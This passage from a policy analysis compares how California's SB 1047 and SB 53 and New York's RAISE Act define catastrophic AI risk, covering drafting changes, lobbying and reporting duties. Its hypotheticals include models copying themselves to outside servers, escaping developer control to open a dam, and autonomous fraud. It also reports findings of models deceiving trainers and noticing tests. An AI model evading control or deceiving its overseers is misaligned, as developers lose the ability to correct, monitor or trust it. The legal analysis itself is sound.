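- **CBRN weapons:** someone creates or uses one in a way that results in mass casualties.
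- **Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure:** a model conducts the attacks, or gives precise instructions for them, and they cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.
- **Autonomous crime:** a model acts with limited human oversight and causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Its conduct must result in death, serious injury or loss of property, and must be something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.
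- **Other grave harms:** the harm is to public safety and security and is of comparable severity to the other three.

SB 1047 doesn't say how many casualties count as "mass casualties". A court would have had to decide whether 60 people injured by a nerve agent were enough, whereas the later laws specify more than 50. The bill's $500 million threshold is half the later laws' figure and at most one four-hundredth of the "hundreds of billions" in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

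The weapons category had no dollar threshold. If someone had used a model's help to build a radiological bomb that injured few people but caused $2 billion in losses by making a business district unusable, a prosecutor would have had to rely on the category of other grave harms. The cyberattack category had a geographical limit, because the bill defined critical infrastructure by the effect its loss would have "in the state". An attack on the Texas power grid would have counted only if losing that grid would also have seriously harmed California.

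SB 1047's list of critical harms does not include loss of control, the third danger in Biden's order. A model that copied itself to rented servers and hurt nobody would not have caused a critical harm. Instead, the bill would have required developers to file an incident report on the escape of a model's weights, or on autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

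### How the definition changed between drafts

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) already had all four categories when Wiener introduced it. Legislators spent the next six months changing the categories' details. The middle column below shows the amendments that an Assembly committee proposed in June.

| | February 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
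|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the model | The harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model | The model caused or enabled the harm | The model caused or materially enabled the harm |
| CBRN weapons | Mass casualties | Same | Same |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million in damage | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Same, if the model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions |
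| Autonomous crime | $500 million in damage from any breach of the Penal Code | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a serious or violent felony | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
| Residual clause | Other threats of comparable severity | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Same |
| Public information | No separate exclusion | Excluded if publicly accessible | Excluded if reasonably accessible to an ordinary person |

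The June change closed a gap in the cyberattack category. Under the February wording, an attack that shut down hospitals and killed hundreds of patients would have fallen outside the category if it caused less than $500 million in damage.

The February version also explicitly tested for uplift, covering only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, explains that the committee removed this test because, if an autonomous robot went on a stabbing spree, its maker could argue that the stabbings would have been just as easy without the model. Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee wrote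 an exclusion for that. It admitted that the new wording was imperfect, partly because information on the internet might have come from another advanced AI. The final text excludes only information available from sources other than the models the bill covers.

The August amendments to SB 1047 brought back the uplift requirement in terms drawn from tort law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the sponsoring organisations, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a developer would be responsible only if its model had "materially enabled" the attacker. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. Calvin also explained that, under the phrase "ordinary person", the harm would still count if a model synthesised obscure virology papers with an expert's skill and so helped someone release a bioweapon,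 even though every paper was public. The enacted laws lack that phrase, which leaves such a case less certain.

For part of August, the cyberattack category was narrower than in the final text. The summary describes it as covering only a model that provides "precise instructions", and ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* gives similar wording. Read literally, that would have covered a model that told a hacker how to carry out an attack, but not one that carried out the attack itself. The second case would have had to fall under autonomous crime. The August 22 version covers both.

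### The residual clause and help for human attackers

The laws that California, New York and Illinois later enacted lack two features of this definition. One is the residual clause, which covered other grave harms. A prosecutor could have argued that it included the physical sabotage of a dam, for example, if a model had materially helped.

Courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the listed items, and the clause also required the harm to affect "public safety and security". Mass unemployment would probably have failed that requirement, whatever it cost. A stolen election is harder to classify because it arguably damages public security but is difficult to compare with mass casualties or a sum of money.

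The residual clause was also the only part of the definition that could cover a new danger without new legislation. The bill let a state agency update the compute thresholds every year but gave it no power to add to the list of harms. The clause would have created uncertainty for developers, who would have had to test for dangers that nobody had named.

SB 1047 also covers models that help a human hacker. Suppose a ransomware gang asks a model for the exact commands that will disable a city's water treatment plants, then enters them itself, causing $600 million in damage. The bill covers this case because the model gave precise instructions. The cyberattack provisions in the enacted laws don't, because they apply only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here people directed every step.

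The bill doesn't define "precise", but the word would have excluded some of the help a model can give an attacker. An explanation of how a type of software flaw works would hardly count as precise instructions for an attack if the attacker still had to find a vulnerable target. Malicious code written for a particular target fits the term better.

### Where the categories came from

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and the outside organisations that promote it are its sponsors. Wiener was SB 1047's author, with Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as co-authors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) lists the bill's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, none of which is an AI developer.

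Wiener said that the bill drew heavily on Biden's order, KQED reported, and the text supports this. Both documents use the threshold of 10^26 operations. Both define a large computing cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking" of over 100 gigabits per second, with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The bill's rules on what cloud providers must ask their customers repeat the order's list of payment details, including the "virtual currency wallet". The bill's drafters clearly worked from the order, and CBRN weapons and cyberattacks are two of the order's three examples of risk.

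The evidence that lawmakers borrowed from company policies concerns methods more than risk categories. In 2023 Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 294, a forerunner of SB 1047. It would have required AI labs to "practice responsible scaling", according to his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. The phrase is close to the title of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, although ARC Evals was developing a similar framework at the time. The February 2024 version of SB 1047 went further and required developers to follow "covered guidance", which included the testing procedures of other companies with comparable models. Under the final text, a court could compare a developer's protocol with its competitors' when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

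The bill's list matches the company policies less closely. OpenAI's policy included persuasion, which the bill left out. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a category based on whether a model's conduct would be criminal, and their damage thresholds were hundreds of times higher than the bill's. Google DeepMind's framework can't have been a source for the original list, because it came out three months after Wiener introduced the bill.

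A common source, the White House commitments of July 2023, explains more of the overlap. Biden's order required test results on nearly the same dangers that the commitments list, and the bill's supporters cited both documents. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, from the campaign's website, argued that the commitments and the order called for similar actions and that many developers were already taking them.

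The companies did influence this common source. They were parties to the White House agreement. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate committee that AI might greatly accelerate bioweapons work within two to three years. In its notes on the order, CNAS cited his testimony as an example of industry and government leaders' concern about biology. Two months earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. So the companies helped put these dangers on the government's agenda, but there is only weak evidence that Wiener took his list from their written policies.

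### Objections from companies, researchers and Congress

The original version of SB 1047 let a developer escape most duties by certifying, before it trained a model, that the model would have no hazardous capability. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a marked-up spring draft, renamed this certificate a "limited duty exemption" but kept the arrangement. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the arrangement confusing and abolished the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would have to assess the risk of critical harm.

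The Chamber objected more broadly that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. It also called the requirements vague and said developers would be liable for failing to foresee and block "any harmful use of their models by others". The liability claim overstates the final text, which covered only critical harms, required reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer had not materially enabled. The vagueness objection is stronger against the residual clause.

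Other critics thought the list covered the wrong harms. techyes reported that critics including OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chamber and two Democratic members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, had called the bill too focused on catastrophic harms and a danger to small open-source developers, among other complaints. Lofgren wrote to Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also objected that the bill did nothing about bias and deepfakes. Other researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, supported it.

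Wiener replied that he was only asking large labs to do what they had already committed to, and that the bill was "well calibrated" to foreseeable risks. The committee's analysis called the bill's risk assessments "the bare minimum" and noted that they broadly matched procedures the developers already claimed to follow. These are good answers to the charge that the bill was burdensome, but not to Lofgren's objection. If the companies' commitments also leave out discrimination, matching them doesn't show that the list is complete. A better reply would have been that other laws and bills could deal with discrimination and deepfakes, since the bill left existing duties and remedies in place.

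Anthropic's position shifted after the August amendments. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company now saw value in requiring safety protocols and tying them to liability. The first of its remaining concerns was enforcement before any harm had occurred, in particular the state's power to set binding rules for auditors. This objection would apply whatever harms the bill listed.

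### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted regulation based on empirical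 evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Governor Newsom did not cite the list of harms as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. His closest point was about high-risk settings, which suggests more concern for everyday uses such as medical or hiring decisions, but he did not ask the legislature to add or remove a category. He also did not criticise the $500 million threshold or the residual clause. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later after a working group of experts had reported, dropped the residual clause and kept a compute threshold of the kind he had criticised.

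## California's SB 53

SB 53, Senator Wiener's second frontier AI bill, at first protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In July 2025 Wiener expanded it into a transparency law, drawing on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. The version Newsom signed in September defines catastrophic risk in about 200 words, and most of the act's duties depend on that definition.

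### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

On June 17, 2025, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published its final report, which endorsed no particular bill. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had objected that SB 1047 did nothing about bias and deepfakes. The group relied for its account of the dangers on the first International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by Yoshua Bengio. That report's list of risks is much longer than any company's and includes cyberattacks and biological attacks, but also voice-cloning scams, biased or false output, job losses, market concentration and copyright infringement.

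The experts found clear evidence of harm from scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations. They found the evidence less clear, though growing, for large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control.

SB 53 deals mainly with the less certain dangers. In the preamble, which AGORA reproduces, legislators expressed concern about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". This wording is almost identical to the experts' list of uncertain risks, except that it leaves out the effects on jobs.

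There is a good argument for legislating for the risks with weaker evidence. The working group recommended transparency and incident reporting partly to produce evidence, and a state learns most from these measures about the risks it understands least. Prosecutors, for example, already know that fraud happens without reading a company's risk assessment. But the same argument would support requiring reports on large-scale job losses, which SB 53 does not do.

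The working group had left labour out because of how it interpreted Newsom's request. It also left out the environmental effects of data centres and "the full range of specific ways in which AI capabilities can be misused". It described these as further challenges to work on and did not suggest that they mattered less.

#### Evidence from the companies

Much of the group's evidence on weapons and loss of control came from developers. In February 2025 OpenAI had rated its risk as "medium" for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. The group also cited OpenAI's o3, which outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists at answering questions about laboratory work, though this is only part of what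 an attacker would have to do. For loss of control, it cited models that deceive their trainers or recognise when someone is testing them, and called these effects "currently benign".

The three companies had results to report on biology, cyberattacks and autonomy because their own policies required those tests. None of the companies had a threshold for something like the number of jobs a model could replace. Company categories therefore probably influenced SB 53 through the evidence these tests produced, whether or not the bill's drafters copied a company's list.

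The group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. This is close to the companies' idea of uplift. The bill's supporters later used the idea of marginal risk to justify the list of dangers, while opponents used it to argue for a shorter list.

The group wanted criteria for incident reporting that were broad enough to catch unforeseen dangers, and observed that a state could define incidents by their results, such as harm to life, physical property or finances, without listing every cause. But it also recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that important reports wouldn't get lost among trivial ones, and widening the criteria later. Legislators started narrowly but gave no agency the power to widen the criteria.

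### How likely and how large the harm must be

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a "foreseeable and material risk" but doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as foreseeable or material. A developer that estimates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack can't tell from the statute whether that risk is material. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, includes a complaint from the trade group Chamber of Progress that the definition lacked clear and objective thresholds. The complaint is fair about probability, but the bill gave exact figures for harm.

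The risk may arise from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment," so the developer need not have released the model. "Storage" would cover an unused model on a company's servers, where thieves could copy its weights.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 exceeds the threshold of 50. An incident also qualifies if it causes more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The act defines property as "tangible or intangible", so a stolen trade secret can count. The act excludes falls in share prices, so if hackers destroyed $400 million worth of a company's data and its market value then fell by $5 billion, the property loss would still be $400 million.

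The dollar threshold applies to every pathway, including weapons, so SB 53 covers a radiological bomb that hurts few people but causes more than $1 billion in property losses. SB 1047 could have covered such a bomb only through its residual clause.

All the harm must come from a "single incident". Suppose a model running without supervision defrauds 60,000 people of $20,000 each over six months, taking $1.2 billion in total. If every fraud is a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. A prosecutor could argue that the whole operation was one incident. The July draft also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", so it would have made that argument unnecessary.

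### The three pathways

#### Help with weapons

The first pathway, "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, is the only one that plainly covers help given to a person. The model's contribution counts if it is expert-level and material, even if the person supervises the model closely, writes every prompt and carries out every step by hand.

#### Cyberattacks and other crimes without supervision

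The cyberattack pathway requires the model itself to carry out the attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It therefore excludes a model that writes an intruder's malicious code and explains each command, even if the attack shuts down hospitals and kills 60 patients. Equally detailed help to a poisoner with a nerve agent is covered by the weapons pathway.

Under this condition, a criminal's oversight of an AI agent takes the attack out of the definition, even though safety engineers usually want more human oversight. A hacker who approves each intrusion is plainly supervising, but one who chooses the targets and collects the stolen data days later may not be. The act doesn't define "meaningful" or "cyberattack", but it drops SB 1047's requirement that the target of a cyberattack be critical infrastructure.

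The same condition applies to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Theft includes theft by false pretense, which is why the autonomous fraud described above could qualify. This is also the only part of the act that covers a harm for which Bengio's experts found clear evidence, and it covers that harm only at enormous scale.

The list of crimes leaves gaps. It includes murder, which requires malice that a merely careless killer usually lacks, but not manslaughter. If a hospital let a model set drug doses without review and the model's errors killed 60 patients, a court would have to ask what crime a human would have committed by making the same errors. If the errors were grossly negligent, the crime would probably be involuntary manslaughter, so SB 53's list wouldn't cover it. SB 1047's final text did cover gross negligence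 and recklessness. Courts would also have to decide how to attribute intent or malice to a model, because SB 53 gives no guidance on this.

#### Evading control

The third pathway covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", a category absent from SB 1047's critical harms. The pathway doesn't require a crime or a particular kind of weapon, so for models that have evaded control, it partly serves as a catch-all for harms the other pathways don't cover. For example, if a model escapes its developer's control and then opens the gates of a dam, drowning 60 people, the flood counts even though no other pathway mentions dams.

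Evasion of human control is also the vaguest of the three risks. Chamber of Progress objected in a letter to the committee that it was abstract and lacked clear technical criteria, and legislators didn't add any. An agent that copies itself to an outside server against orders has clearly evaded control, but one that deletes the wrong database because it misunderstood an instruction probably hasn't.

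Jailbreaks are harder to classify. When a user persuades a model to break its safety rules, the developer loses some control, but "evading" describes the user's action better than the model's. If a court disagreed, this pathway might bring some attacks by human hackers using a model's help back into the definition.

### The exclusions and the missing residual clause

The act excludes risks from four sources:

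- **Public information** from a source other than a foundation model.
- **Lawful activity of the federal government.** A military operation that uses a frontier model lawfully would fall under this exclusion, but an unlawful one would not. A separate clause disapplies the act where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.
- **Harm caused together with other software,** if the model didn't materially contribute. This changes little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.
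- **Lost equity value,** however large.

SB 53 omits SB 1047's residual clause for other grave harms. The July 8 draft didn't contain one either, so opponents didn't bargain it away that summer.

The committee defended the list by saying that each capability had required "expert-level knowledge" before frontier models. This is a reasonable explanation for including pathogens and large cyberattacks, but a poor one for assault and theft, which need no expertise, and for evading control, which isn't something human experts used to do. A better defence of those items is that a model could act at a speed and scale no human criminal could match, and the committee did mention that models can operate with little human prompting.

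The act also provides no regular way to add dangers to its definition of catastrophic risk. Its yearly review concerns which models and companies the act covers. The working group had warned that early policy choices can persist long after their weaknesses become known. Its example was the internet, whose designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's worm compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day, and many of the underlying weaknesses remained as the network became commercial. A statute is easier to amend than the internet's protocols, but New York and Illinois have already adopted much the same definition.

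### Changes between July and September 2025

Most of the narrowing took place between the July 8 draft and the September 5 text. The main participants were Wiener, the Assembly committee and a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce ("coalition" in the table), which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

| | July 8 draft | Enacted text | Who asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
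| Casualties | More than 100 | More than 50 | The change is among the committee's July amendments, with no reason given |
| Structure | A separate definition of "dangerous capability" | One definition of catastrophic risk | The coalition asked for unified terms |
| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident | The coalition objected to the wider wording |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in an attack | The model attacks without meaningful human oversight | The coalition objected to "assist" |
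| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight | The committee's amendments added murder and assault; the coalition objected to "limited human intervention" |
| Exclusions | None | Four | The coalition asked for three of them; nobody is on record as asking for the one on equity |

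The change from 100 casualties to 50 widened the definition. Wiener accepted it along with the committee's other amendments. The July analysis gives reasons for several of the other amendments, including the new revenue threshold, but doesn't explain the change in the casualty figure.

The later changes closely match the coalition's letter, which was printed in the July analysis. The coalition argued that existing software could already help with a cyberattack, so listing this as a dangerous capability failed the working group's test of marginal risk. It also proposed leaving out blackmail, theft by deception, public data, immaterial contributions, cyber threats and "federation operation", which presumably meant federal operations. Legislators excluded public data, immaterial contributions and lawful federal activity, but they kept extortion and theft by false pretense and only narrowed the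 cyber pathway.

The objection about cyberattacks has some merit. Hackers already had tools that automated parts of their work, and a model that saves a skilled attacker an hour adds little danger. But legislators could have excluded trivial help with cyberattacks, while still covering the most serious help, by using the words "expert-level" and "materially contribute", as they did in the weapons pathway.

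By September, the wording of the cyber pathway had changed, and writing malware for a human attacker was no longer enough to bring a model within it. In its analysis that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still justified the pathway by explaining that a frontier model could "write the underlying code for a virus or malware" as well as find weaknesses autonomously.

The committee listed the merged definitions, the new exclusions and the narrower incidents among changes made "to address opposition concerns", which credits opponents as a group without showing who requested each change. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. In September the coalition still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. It evidently found the list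 of dangers acceptable by then, because the objections that the committee printed now concerned matters such as penalties, trade secrets and companies that modify another developer's model.

### Duties that depend on the definition

A danger that fits the definition brings six sets of duties with it:

- **The framework.** Besides its thresholds and safeguards, a large frontier developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must review the document every year and, after any material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
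- **Release reports.** A large developer's published summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments must include their results and the role of outside evaluators.
- **Internal use.** A large developer's regular summaries of assessments that concern its own use of its models go to the Office of Emergency Services.
- **Honest statements.** The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.
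- **Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents.
- **Whistleblowers.** The act bans retaliation against covered employees. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month, and inform its officers and directors every quarter.

The definition also limits what local governments can do. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city couldn't set its own rules on testing models for bioweapon risks, for example, but this clause wouldn't stop it from regulating a chatbot's effect on children. A broader definition would therefore have reduced cities' powers as well as adding to developers' duties.

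Several of these duties were stricter in the July version of the bill, which would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. Amendments that Wiener accepted that month would also have required yearly independent audits from 2030. By September, the bill required confidential summaries of the assessments instead and no longer required audits. The maximum penalty had also fallen from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it.

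SB 53 requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risks only as far as its own framework promises. The advocacy group ARI, in a memo arguing against SB 53 as a model for federal law, pointed out that a company could identify a substantial risk in a model already in use and have no statutory obligation to mitigate it. ARI also argued that a company could drop a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. That is nearly right, but the company must also publish a justification, which journalists and legislators can challenge. Even so, a company that writes a persuasive justification could weaken its commitments considerably without breaking the law.

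### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The July draft would have required many more reports than the enacted text does.

| Incident | July 8 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
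| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Reportable | Same |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model's deception of its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | Always reportable | Reportable if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

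The change to the first row matters most. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California. The theft might still lead to a catastrophe a year later, after the thieves had removed the model's safeguards, and by then a warning would be too late to be useful.

Opponents can fairly answer that "unauthorized access" is broad enough to include an employee opening the wrong folder, which a state office with limited staff doesn't need to hear about. The coalition also argued that developers couldn't report incidents in systems they didn't control, which is a real difficulty once other companies have modified an open model. Legislators could have addressed the first concern by requiring reports of any actual theft of weights. Instead, they required reports only when the access leads to injury, which excludes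 an employee's mistake but also excludes theft by foreign spies without injury.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But three of the four kinds of incident require someone to have been harmed already, so only the deception category clearly works as an early warning. For example, a developer that learns that people planning an attack hold stolen model weights may have no 24-hour duty until the first victim is injured.

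In July, Wiener had agreed to add a fifth kind of incident that developers would have to report: the first time a model reached one of their own thresholds for a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report that Astra had met the company's critical cybersecurity threshold, which it announced voluntarily in September 2026. The enacted law requires developers to publish a summary of test results only when they release a model, so a dangerous model kept inside the company appears at most in a confidential filing.

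The whistleblower part of SB 53 has its own, slightly wider definitions. It covers foundation models of any size, and its "critical safety incidents" include theft of or tampering with model weights that causes property damage, not only injury. These definitions affect which employees are protected, since the act covers staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. They don't widen the company's duty to report, so a security engineer's job might involve a "critical safety incident" under the whistleblower rules that the employer never has to disclose to the Office of Emergency Services.

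The public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review reports from developers. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents, with details anonymised and combined.

### How much came from company policy

The clearest evidence that SB 53 derives from company policy is the preamble's finding that voluntary frameworks were already an "industry best practice". Legislators concluded that the public needed mandatory, standardised reports, and so required large companies to do what the leading ones already did.

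Senator Scott Wiener's July 9 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, also states that SB 53 "codifies" the voluntary commitments developers made at the Seoul summit. In a letter of support printed in the committee's September analysis, Anthropic likewise wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted similar approaches.

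The committee borrowed at least one detail directly. When Wiener agreed in July to a revenue threshold of $100 million, the committee noted that Anthropic had recently referred to the same figure in its proposed transparency framework.

All this shows that the duty to publish and follow a framework came from the companies, but it is weaker evidence that the list of dangers did. The Seoul commitments didn't name any dangers, so a law codifying them could have covered almost any severe risk. The definition's wording comes more from SB 1047, which already had categories for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime. The committee named SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the working group's report as the bill's inspirations. No early company policy had a category for theft or assault, and Anthropic and OpenAI set their severity thresholds far higher than the bill's.

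The working group links the companies to the list more directly. It wrote that industry safety frameworks might offer "a pathway for industry consensus" on which risks to track and how to measure them. It also used the companies' test results as its main new evidence. Legislators then named three of the risks described in its report, and the companies were already testing for all three.

### Company categories under the act

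SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require the developer to organise its framework around the law's three pathways. A developer may keep its existing categories if they cover the same risks, though some don't match the pathways exactly.

The risk categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* only partly match those in SB 53. Its tracked categories for biological and chemical weapons and for cybersecurity correspond to parts of the act's weapons and cyber pathways. The framework treats nuclear and radiological weapons, self-replication and long-range autonomy only as research categories, but the act covers all four kinds of CBRN weapon and any evasion of control that could cause harm on the required scale. OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, which has no pathway of its own in the act and would matter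 legally only if it made one of the listed disasters more likely.

The severity figures don't match either. A chemical attack that would kill 200 people, four times California's figure of 50, might still fall below the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of severe harm. OpenAI's separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses the statutory figures.

That document and Google DeepMind's framework both cover harmful manipulation, which is not on the California list. A company that operates in Europe has a separate reason to cover it, because manipulation is one of the EU code's specified systemic risks.

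California may not be able to enforce a company's promises about risks that the act does not treat as catastrophic. The act penalises a large developer that breaks its own "frontier AI framework", but it defines that term as protocols for catastrophic risks. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for political manipulation and then skips the tests. Its lawyers could argue that this promise was not legally part of the framework, even if it appeared in the same document as the bioweapons tests. The attorney general might answer that the company must comply with everything in the published document, but the statutory definition favours the company's argument.

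## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, four weeks before Senator Wiener turned California's SB 53 into a transparency bill. The RAISE Act listed fewer dangers than the version of SB 53 enacted that autumn, but unlike SB 53, it prohibited companies from releasing a model that was too dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers replace nearly all of it with California's wording. Illinois adopted the same definition of catastrophic risk in 2026 and added a yearly audit.

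### Critical harm in the June 2025 text

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm counts only if a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled it in one of two ways. Either someone creates or uses a CBRN weapon, or a model acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and does something that, if a human did it, would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or would amount to soliciting or aiding such a crime.

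Bores told Pluribus News that the RAISE Act was a "simplified and streamlined bill" aimed at the same problem as SB 1047. Its wording on autonomous crime closely follows SB 1047's, but he and Gounardes left out the earlier bill's residual clause and its category for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An unsupervised cyberattack would usually have qualified anyway under the wording on autonomous crime, because breaking into computers is a crime of intent in New York.

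It is less clear whether the bill covered a model that helps a human criminal. Aiding a crime normally means helping somebody else commit it, so a chatbot that guides a user through building a conventional bomb has arguably aided a crime. But the model also had to act without meaningful human intervention, and the user's prompts might count as intervention. If they do, the words about aiding cover very little, which is a reason for a court not to count them. This argument isn't available under the enacted laws, because their lists of crimes don't mention aiding.

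If a person's actions came between the model and the harm, the bill set three further tests. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm through reasonable changes to its design, security or safety protocols. In the nerve-agent attack described earlier, the last test would depend on whether better safeguards would have stopped the model from helping.

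#### The deployment ban

The bill would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and testing, so a company couldn't have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only in-house to write its software. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

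The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) discusses the ban under the heading "Strict Liability". That label seems too strong, because the ban applied only if a risk was unreasonable. A developer could have argued that its precautions made the remaining risk acceptable.

#### Why the sponsors chose these harms

The sponsors drew much of their case from the companies. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices. As in California, legislators used a company's test for one of its own risk categories as evidence for a category in the law.

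Bores also presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their earlier promises. In IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, he said it largely replicated voluntary commitments from the Biden administration and the Seoul summit, and that "we're holding them to even less than what they promised".

The bill's definition left out some of the dangers its sponsors described. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes their statement of the bill's purpose, which names cyberattacks, bioweapons and models that circumvent their developers' controls. In another statement, published by the New York State Senate, Gounardes added severe financial crimes. The definition had a separate pathway for bioweapons, and cyberattacks and financial crimes could qualify as autonomous crime. It had no pathway for circumventing controls, although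 developers had to describe how they would test for it. Gounardes also quoted a warning from the first International AI Safety Report that begins with large-scale effects on jobs, which the bill didn't cover.

### How the governor replaced the text

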